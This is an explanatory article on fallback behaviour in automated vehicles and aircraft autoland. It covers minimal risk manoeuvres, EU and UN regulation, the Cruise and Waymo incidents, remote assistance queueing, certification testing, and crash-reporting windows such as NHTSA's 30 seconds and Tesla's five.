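Standards call the stable, stopped state at the end of the manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while an urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might halt immediately. The shuttle is moving slowly, and driving on without its main view ahead could be worse than blocking the street.

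ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) sets requirements for the two simplest types, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. These are the easiest for a damaged car to perform, but on a fast road they can leave it in the path of other traffic. A driver approaching at 130 km/h who takes 2 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 181 metres to stop. If a bend, a crest or fog hides the stationary car until the driver is closer than that, the driver has to swerve to avoid hitting it.

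The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) asked whether a car stopped in an active lane has reached a minimal risk condition. In its analysis, a Level 4 system that can't reach the safe state expected of it has failed, even though it should still reduce the risk as far as it can. Without that distinction, a manufacturer could count every stop as a success.

### Rules for vehicles with no human fallback

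The European Union has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or between fixed points, as well as automated valet parking. The European Commission (2026) amended it to add separate specifications for valet parking. The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 is broader. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the new rules separate features that need a "fallback user" from those that don't. Both kinds must be able to reach what the UN now calls a mitigated risk condition.

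| | EU rules as adopted in 2022 | 2026 UN regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the fallback | Leaving the ODD, a failure that prevents driving, a crash | Include the same three, a user who fails to take over, and a remote order to stop |
| Where to stop | The safest possible place, given traffic and the road | No fixed end state |
| Braking | Aim for no more than 4 m/s², except after a severe failure | Depends on the situation and the system, according to draft guidance on the process |
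| Moving off again | Only after self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone | Duties after the stop still under discussion |

The UN column relies on working papers that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The possible outcomes in the draft guidance are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking spot. That freedom suits a regulation covering everything from shuttles to lorries, but it leaves many decisions to the manufacturer's safety case. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes wording under which both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe, lawful place after leaving the ODD. In a comment on GlobalAutoRegs, SAE also pointed out that the regulation doesn't require a report when a vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place.

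When a car has a fallback user, the conditions under which it uses its fallback instead of handing back control may still change. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that the system should be able to take back full control if the person isn't driving safely. They also want it to skip the handback and go straight to the fallback when there is too little time for a transition, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

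Under the EU rules, a vehicle that a person can also drive may switch between manual and fully automated driving only at a standstill, so control is not handed back while it is moving.

### Landing an aircraft without its pilot

Many airliners can land automatically, but the crew has to choose the airport, set up the approach and lower the landing gear. An emergency autoland system does all of this itself. Garmin introduced one for small aircraft in 2019, and King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that more than 1,700 aircraft have it.

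A pilot or passenger can start Garmin's Autoland with a button. It also starts by itself after a loss of cabin pressure, or when the pilot hasn't interacted with the aircraft for a certain time. Inactivity is an ambiguous sign, because a healthy pilot may touch nothing for long stretches of a cruise. A short time limit would cause false activations, but a long one would use up fuel and delay a sick pilot's arrival at a hospital.

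The system then looks for an airport within range that has a runway with a suitable satellite-guided approach, weighing runway length, weather, terrain and the fuel on board. It may fly several minutes past the nearest airport to reach a longer runway with less crosswind. On the way, it broadcasts what it is going to do on the emergency frequency and the airport's own frequency. It lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

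Garmin's Autoland was first used from start to finish in an emergency on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew a wide circle to line up with the runway, and landed the plane safely.

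Neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator said the pilots left the system on because of cloud, ice, mountains and the unexplained loss of pressure, and that they were ready to take over. It also described the emergency systems as "binary (all-or-nothing)", so the pilots couldn't keep some of the automation and do the rest themselves.

Autoland nevertheless announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. The tower controller treated the aircraft as having no working radio and cleared it to land on any runway. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) quotes the FAA as saying the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. The false announcement did no harm here because it cleared the way for the aircraft. But a controller who believes nobody is flying may not expect the pilots to take over and change course.

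The flight is good evidence that the system can choose an airport and land in real icing and cloud. It is much weaker evidence of how reliably Autoland detects an unresponsive pilot, because cabin pressure triggered the system. A single landing also can't establish a failure rate.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

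The software had wrongly classed the crash as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic makes sense after a minor side impact, because it clears the lane and protects the passengers. Engineers from Exponent, a consultancy that Cruise's lawyers had hired, found that a camera had captured the woman's legs but that the software did not classify or track them correctly. They concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

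California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger and the company's failure to give it full information about the crash. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to a collision. The company estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet driving a million miles a month, that is between once in 10 months and once in about 8 years.

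An event this rare might never appear in testing, but a rule could have covered it by requiring the car to stay still after any collision with a possible pedestrian until something confirms that the space under and around the car is clear. Some cars would then block a lane after hitting a plastic bag or a kerb, but that is usually a much smaller harm.

The EU's 2022 rules only partly address the problem. After a crash, the vehicle must aim to stop and then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. It needs confirmation that it is in a safe state before it resumes normal operation, but the rules don't explicitly require this before the manoeuvre. A manufacturer could comply by keeping the vehicle where it stopped, or could repeat Cruise's mistake by moving it to the roadside as the safer place.

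### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, some of them blocking traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

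Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The power cut caused a surge in these requests, and the cars waited for answers. Waymo said they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. This shows that the cars could usually handle a dead signal, but the figure doesn't include how many got stuck or for how long.

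A single car can reasonably wait for confirmation at an unfamiliar junction, but many cars waiting at once can hold up buses and fire engines during an emergency. Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

The people who answered these requests provided remote assistance. An assistant looks at images from the car and answers a question, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggests a route around an obstruction. The car keeps steering, braking and watching for obstacles. In remote driving, however, a person controls the steering and brakes over a network.

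The difference between remote driving and remote assistance matters most when the connection is slow. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres before a remote driver sees what its cameras recorded, and farther before the steering command arrives. A slow connection to a remote assistant usually only holds the car up, because the car itself still has to avoid collisions. But an assistant can give a wrong answer, and the car may act on it.

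A British paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes two further kinds of remote support. Remote fleet management involves observing vehicles without driving them, and remote termination disables automated driving until someone lifts the order. The European Commission allows a "remote intervention operator" to request a stop, confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle has proposed, or request that it move to a better place at up to 6 km/h, but not to drive it. If a manufacturer relies on such an operator, the vehicle must have cameras covering its interior and surroundings, and passengers must be able to call for help.

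The UN drafting group left remote assistance for later work, according to a list on GlobalAutoRegs. The British paper suggests that new requirements may need to cover what a vehicle does when expected remote support doesn't arrive, which was the problem in San Francisco.

### When many cars ask at once

Suppose 300 robotaxis share five remote assistants, and each answer takes half a minute on average. On an ordinary day, each car sends about one request for help an hour. The assistants receive 5 requests a minute and can answer 10. If requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of less than 2 seconds.

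Then the power fails, and each car needs help after every 2 minutes of driving. If nobody had to wait, the cars would send 300 ÷ 2.5 = 120 requests a minute, twelve times what the assistants can answer. The queue grows until nearly all the cars are in it, since a waiting car doesn't send new requests. Each car then gets one answer every 300 ÷ 10 = 30 minutes:

average wait = 30 − 2 − 0.5 = 27.5 minutes

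At any moment, about 20 cars are driving, 5 are getting an answer and 275 are waiting. The table shows what more staff or fewer requests would achieve:

| Situation | Average wait | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 5 assistants | Under 2 seconds | Almost none |
| Power cut, 5 assistants | 27.5 minutes | 275 |
| Power cut, 20 assistants | 5 minutes | 200 |
| Power cut, 5 assistants, one request per 20 minutes of driving | 9.5 minutes | 95 |
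| Power cut, 5 assistants, one request per 40 minutes of driving | About 10 seconds | About 1 |

Even with four times the staff, two-thirds of the fleet would still be waiting for help. The company would need at least 60 assistants to keep up, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Having the cars request help less often works far better than adding staff, but they then have to cross more junctions without help while the traffic lights are out. The company could also keep cars out of the affected area, or have them pull clear of the junction before requesting help. A power cut may also weaken the mobile network, so the cars need a plan for when no one answers.

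### Can a safe stop replace the handback?

If a car can always stop safely by itself, a driver who is slow to take over is no longer dangerous. The manufacturer doesn't have to guess how many seconds someone reading or sleeping needs to respond, and the driver can take over at a standstill, with time to look around. The EU's ban on changing modes while moving follows this reasoning. The argument is most convincing for a slow shuttle, or for a car that can reach a parking place whenever it has to stop driving itself.

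If cars on a motorway always stopped instead of asking the driver to take over, the number of stops would be a problem. In the earlier example, 100,000 cars each issued one transition demand a week, and about 1,000 of the handbacks came late. Even if every late handback ended in a stop, there would be about 1,000 stops a week instead of 100,000. A more capable car could leave at the next exit and park, but its ODD would have to include slip roads and ordinary streets. Until a car can do that, asking an awake driver to take over is safer than stopping in a lane or on a narrow shoulder.

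Stopping also depends on equipment that may have failed. A driver can sometimes help, for example by steering when the sensors fail, but can do little more than the computer if the brakes fail. In such a failure, backup brakes and steering therefore help more than a faster transition demand.

Someone also has to deal with the vehicle after it stops. A police officer may need it moved to let an ambulance pass, or a passenger may need help. Draft UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, allows a manufacturer to comply with police instructions by transferring control to a fallback user, using remote intervention or letting the officer drive. A person has to do these jobs, but rarely has to respond within 10 seconds.

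The argument is weakest for aircraft. Autoland can replace an incapacitated pilot, but King Air Magazine notes that it is only for emergencies. It also needs a reachable runway and working sensors, and a loss of airspeed data like the one on Air France flight 447 could deprive it of information it needs to fly the approach. A pilot who is fit to fly therefore remains a useful fallback and has to be able to take over in the air.

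## Testing the handback before approval and recording it in service

Before an airliner's autopilot enters service, test pilots make it fail on purpose and then recover the aircraft. Car manufacturers have to show an approval authority that a driver can take over, or that the car will stop if nobody does. These tests cover only the conditions the testers chose, so authorities also collect records after approval to find out how often handbacks go wrong with ordinary pilots and drivers.

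### Making an autopilot fail

Paragraph 100 of the FAA circular splits the test into four steps: inserting the failure, recognising it, waiting out the pilot's assumed reaction time, and recovering. The test crew simulates each failure at the most harmful combination of weight, balance, flap setting, altitude, speed and thrust, with the autothrust on or off, whichever is worse.

The test crew knows when the failure begins, so the manufacturer has to decide beforehand when an unsuspecting pilot would notice it. For slow failures, the manufacturer and the FAA have to agree on this point. On an instrument approach, a display with a row of dots shows how far the aircraft is from the glide path. The FAA considers one dot of deviation a reasonable point of recognition in a shifting wind. Half a dot or less may be suitable in smooth air, when the aircraft normally stays very close to the path.

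The pilot then waits out the reaction time assumed for that phase of flight before starting the recovery, which must not require dangerous manoeuvres or excessive force.

The same test helps to set the minimum height for using the autopilot on approach. If the approach has no vertical guidance and the autopilot has no built-in protection against its own failures, the minimum is typically 50 feet above the runway or twice the height lost after the worst failure, whichever is greater. Suppose that when the pilot acts, the aircraft is 40 feet below its intended path and sinking 25 feet per second too fast. Pulling up with an extra 0.5 g, or 16.1 feet per second squared, stops the excess sinking after a further:

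25² ÷ (2 × 16.1) = 19 feet

The aircraft has lost 59 feet in all, so the minimum height is about 120 feet. If the pilot acted one second later, the aircraft would lose another 25 feet and the minimum would rise to about 170 feet.

For approaches with vertical guidance, the FAA checks the worst failure against a boundary that slopes down to the runway at 1 in 29, or about 2 degrees. A normal glide path slopes at 3 degrees, so the aircraft gets closer to the boundary as it descends. A loss of height that is harmless several miles out could take the aircraft through the boundary near the runway.

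### Overrides and disengagements

Test pilots also push against the engaged autopilot, applying the force more quickly each time, and watch what happens when they let go. They then push too gently to disengage it and check that the automatic trim doesn't build up a dangerous opposing load, as it did at Nagoya. If the autopilot is meant to stay engaged during an override, the pilot pushes for an extended period and then presses the quick disengagement button. To test the autothrust, the pilot overrides the thrust levers with one hand while flying with the other.

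The disengagement button can fail, and the manufacturer has to show by analysis that this is acceptably unlikely. If the manufacturer argues that a pilot could fly on with the autopilot still engaged, this has to be demonstrated through an approach, a landing and the roll along the runway.

Autopilots also disengage by themselves, for example after a sensor failure or an unusual acceleration. The FAA tells manufacturers to investigate these cases throughout the flight envelope and to evaluate the transient, the warnings and the pilot's workload in each. It recommends simulation for any case likely to cause a significant transient.

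To test the autopilot in ice, a manufacturer can fit artificial ice shapes to the aircraft or fly through natural icing. If the autopilot has to compensate heavily, the testers check how clearly the crew can see that the aircraft is out of trim and how the aircraft behaves when the autopilot disengages. They don't normally have to repeat this at every weight, balance and altitude, but they may need more tests if the ice makes a significant difference or the results are marginal.

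### Testing a car's transition demand

UN Regulation 157 divides the assessment of a Level 3 car into an audit of its safety design (Annex 4), track tests (Annex 5) and tests on public roads (Annex 6). The manufacturer gives the technical service a car that is representative of the type. Under the regulation, the audit is particularly important for conditions that the track and road tests do not cover.

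Many of the handback requirements are easy to measure. The table gives possible checks for some of them:

| Requirement | Possible check |
|---|---|
| The demand escalates within 4 seconds | Ignore it and time the change |
| The car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began | Keep ignoring it |
| Built-in screens stop showing films | Play a film and trigger a demand |
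| Braking with no hands on the wheel does not stop the steering | Press the pedal with both hands in the lap |
| A failure that keeps the system from meeting the regulation triggers an immediate demand | Disable a component the system needs |

A track suits these checks because the tester can repeat them safely. A public road adds real traffic, weather and roadworks, but the tester can't control when they occur. If a car leaves its ODD unexpectedly once per 1,000 km, as in an earlier example, a 500 km road test has about a 61% chance of including no such exit. The audit therefore has to cover much of what happens at unplanned exits.

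Later software may also behave differently from the version that passed. The regulation partly addresses this with an identifier for the software relevant to the approval, so that an authority can tell which approved version a car is running.

### The safety case

The UN texts of June 2026 make the manufacturer's safety case central to approval. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's new rules for automated vehicles, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

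For a handback, the argument might combine two figures. Suppose that 1% of drivers respond too late and that the minimum risk manoeuvre fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the two are independent, both go wrong in one demand out of 100,000:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

With 100,000 cars each issuing one demand a week, that would be about one such event a week. But the two may not be independent. A power failure could trigger the demand and also weaken the brakes the car needs for its stop, which would make the true figure higher. An assessor should ask for evidence on shared causes, since testing the warning and the stop separately would miss them.

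California requires manufacturers to describe how their evidence supports the safety case, but not to submit all of it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. The DMV also notes that no overarching safety standard exists for these systems, so manufacturers must state which standards and methods they used. Requiring a description instead of all the evidence keeps the review manageable, but the reviewer sees mainly what the manufacturer chose to include.

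China is adding more fixed requirements. In January 2026, its representative told the UN working party that China's national rules build on the draft global text with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### What the tests leave out

A test pilot who waits 3 seconds before responding to a failure already knows that something has failed, and usually what, so the delay allows for a slow reaction but not for confusion. The pilots of Air France flight 447 took control within seconds but then made the wrong inputs for minutes. In an experiment by Casner and colleagues, surprise made airline pilots respond less consistently.

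The FAA partly addresses this by asking for evaluations with a representative range of pilots, in realistic scenarios that include high workload and possible confusion. The manufacturer should also document what it assumes about pilots' training and skill. But these pilots still know they are taking part in an evaluation. Hiding one failure among many uneventful flights would be more realistic but take far longer to collect the same number of failures.

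Some conditions are too dangerous to test in flight. The FAA neither requires nor recommends flying into severe turbulence or windshear to evaluate an autopilot, and prefers simulators for both. It asks manufacturers to compare the simulator with flight test results, but for the most severe conditions there may be few flight results to compare it with.

Testers can also miss a rare sequence of events, such as the one in the Cruise crash, if nobody thinks of it. Random variation in a simulator can reveal some unexpected combinations, but only of things somebody has put into it.

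### How many handbacks make a convincing test

Suppose that a manufacturer wants to show that fewer than 1 handback in 1,000 fails. If the true failure rate is p and the handbacks are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim the result with 95% confidence, the manufacturer needs enough handbacks to bring that chance down to 5% when p is 1 in 1,000:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

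A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the failure rate. Each failure during the test raises the number needed:

| Failure rate to rule out | Handbacks needed with no failure | With one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

A system that meets the target can still fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 handbacks without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A manufacturer that wants a good chance of passing therefore needs either a system much better than the target or a longer test that allows for some failures.

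Repeated handbacks by the same person are not independent, because someone who is slow once will probably be slow again. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of handbacks per person and r measures how alike one person's results are. If r is 0.1 and each person does 10 handbacks, the manufacturer needs about 5,700 handbacks from 570 people. If each person does 100, it needs almost 33,000 handbacks from about 330 people. Testing more drivers is usually more informative than testing the same ones again.

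Staging 3,000 handbacks on a track at five minutes each would take 250 hours, which is feasible, but the drivers would soon learn to expect them. Collecting 3,000 unplanned exits at one per 1,000 km would take 3 million km of driving. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each issuing one demand per week, would produce 3,000 handbacks in about five hours. Service data can therefore reveal failure rates that no approval test could, if the cars record what happened.

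### Recording who was in control

A Level 3 car must have a data storage system for automated driving. The United Nations regulation defines its purpose as determining how the lane-keeping system and the driver interacted.

A record of the interaction between driver and car could show a late takeover that a record of crash physics might miss. For example, the US definition of a collision event that Tesla uses for its statistics requires an airbag or similar restraint to deploy, or the car's speed to change by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. If a driver took over late and swerved onto the hard shoulder without hitting anything, the incident would probably not meet that definition.

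The times matter most when responsibility is in dispute. Suppose a car issues a transition demand at 14:03:10, the driver takes the wheel at 14:03:19, and the car crashes at 14:03:21. A record of only the last second would show a person driving. The full sequence shows that the driver took 9 seconds to respond and then had control for about 2. If the unit rounds times to the nearest second, the driver could have had control for anywhere from 1 to 3 seconds, so the record may not show whether the driver could still have braked in time. It also can't show what the driver had understood.

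### Crash reports and the 30-second window

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on US public roads. It applies if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. "Engaged" includes an attempt to switch the system on that the car rejected or aborted, so the reports can include crashes in which the driver wrongly believed the system was on.

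| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | Monthly report |
| Only smaller property damage | No report | Monthly report in some cases, for example if no other vehicle was involved |

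The deadlines run from when the company learns of the crash, even if it has not yet verified it.

NHTSA kept the 30-second window to allow for the time a handoff takes and for possible mode confusion, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Changing the window would also make new reports harder to compare with old ones. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation and will reconsider the window then.

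The reports mainly give early warning of defects. NHTSA collected reports of 510 of the 956 crashes in its Autopilot review under earlier versions of the order. But the reports do not show how far each company's cars have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. NHTSA says it did not design the programme to compare technologies. It also declined to add near misses because of the burden on companies, so handbacks that nearly ended in a crash do not appear in the reports.

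Companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential three items that an outsider studying handbacks would want: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its ODD, and the written account of the crash. According to NHTSA, companies reporting under earlier versions of its crash-reporting order also sometimes misclassified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse.

### Tesla's five-second rule

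Tesla uses a shorter window for its published crash rates. Its *Article 39*, a collection of safety data meant to support European approval of Full Self-Driving (FSD), counts a collision as occurring with FSD engaged if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it. Tesla says this allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control, and also captures cases where the system aborts shortly before impact. Tesla's 2020 Impact Report had already described a five-second window for Autopilot as a way to keep the company's statistics conservative.

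The two windows can give different answers about who was driving:

| System last active | Tesla's crash rate | NHTSA's order, if the crash is severe enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds before the crash | FSD engaged | Reportable |
| 12 seconds before | FSD not engaged | Reportable |
| 40 seconds before | FSD not engaged | Not reportable |

At 70 mph, a car covers about 156 metres in 5 seconds and 940 metres in 30. A driver who takes control 12 seconds before a crash may have spent much of that time working out what was happening, but Tesla's rule excludes that crash from the FSD total.

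In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the autonomous vehicle safety specialist Koopman (2025) criticised an earlier Tesla report that used the same rule. He argued that drivers facing an unexpected danger can need much longer than five seconds, and that a 30-second window would probably reveal more crashes to which FSD had contributed. In NHTSA's Autopilot data, a five-second window based on Autosteer could miss up to 12 of the 55 crashes (22%) that followed an apparently accidental steering override, although these crashes are not typical of all handbacks.

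Tesla's figures make it possible to estimate how much the window could matter. From January to October 2025, North American Teslas using FSD had 142 major collisions (those that deployed an airbag or similar restraint) in 1,206 million highway miles. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 2,430 in 11,409 million. The FSD rate was 0.118 per million miles, 45% lower than the manual rate of 0.213.

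If a longer window moved 28 collisions, a fifth of the FSD total, from the manual group to the FSD group, the difference would shrink from 45% to about 33%. The rates would be equal only if about 104 collisions moved. The window is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could make FSD look noticeably safer than it is.

Other differences may matter more. Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust its fleet data for traffic, weather, darkness or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers may use FSD on easier stretches and take over when conditions get worse, which would leave the harder miles in the manual group. Koopman adds that some of the most severe crashes destroy the equipment that reports them to Tesla.

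A 30-second window has a drawback too, because it includes crashes unrelated to the automation. Tesla could separate these from related crashes by publishing collisions according to the time since FSD was last active. Suppose highway drivers switch FSD off once every 20 miles. Over 1,206 million miles, the periods from 5 to 30 seconds after each switch-off would add up to about 27 million miles of manual driving at 65 mph. At the ordinary rate for manual driving, about six major collisions would happen in those miles by chance. A much larger number would suggest that drivers are at greater risk just after taking over.

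### Why California stopped counting disengagements

California used to require companies testing automated cars to report every time a car left autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary cases. Many people used miles driven per disengagement to compare companies. In its statement of reasons, the California DMV says it dropped the reports because they did not provide meaningful safety insights.

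The disengagement count depended heavily on how cautious the test drivers were. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles with identical cars. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and reports 50 disengagements. The other tells its drivers to wait for a clear danger, and reports 5. The second company appears ten times better, although its testing is riskier. A company could also improve its figure by choosing easier roads.

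Disengagements are also poor evidence of failed handbacks. If the car alerts the driver in good time and the driver takes over calmly, the handback has worked, yet the disengagement counted against the company. If the system drives towards a hazard it has not detected and nobody intervenes, there is no disengagement to report.

The DMV approved the replacement rules on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Most of the new reporting starts 120 days after the rules take effect, so late August 2026 at the earliest. Companies testing in the state must now report:

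- Each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably, with the time, place and cause in plain language.
- Each time a driverless car gets stuck, including how long it was stopped, how someone moved it and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.
- Hard braking by the system, above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.
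- The miles driven in autonomous mode, separately for testing with and without a driver.

The California DMV requires the same crash report as NHTSA's order, and will keep requiring it even if NHTSA withdraws the order. Each test car must also store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. The DMV can request similar data when a test driver takes over after a malfunction, which could show whether the car gave a useful warning.

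Companies have to report a malfunction even if their simulations predict that no crash would have followed. This stops them from using simulations to make their figures look better, but someone still has to decide what counts as a malfunction. If a test driver takes over because the car seems to be heading for a line of cones, the company could call it either a system failure or a precaution. Two companies with the same cars could therefore report different numbers. The hard-braking reports leave less room for judgement because they use fixed thresholds, but they can miss cases where a car fails to see a hazard, because it may not brake at all.

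The DMV can use monthly mileage to calculate how often malfunctions force a test driver to take over. That rate, like the takeover times of Google's test drivers, is weak evidence of how well an ordinary owner would respond.
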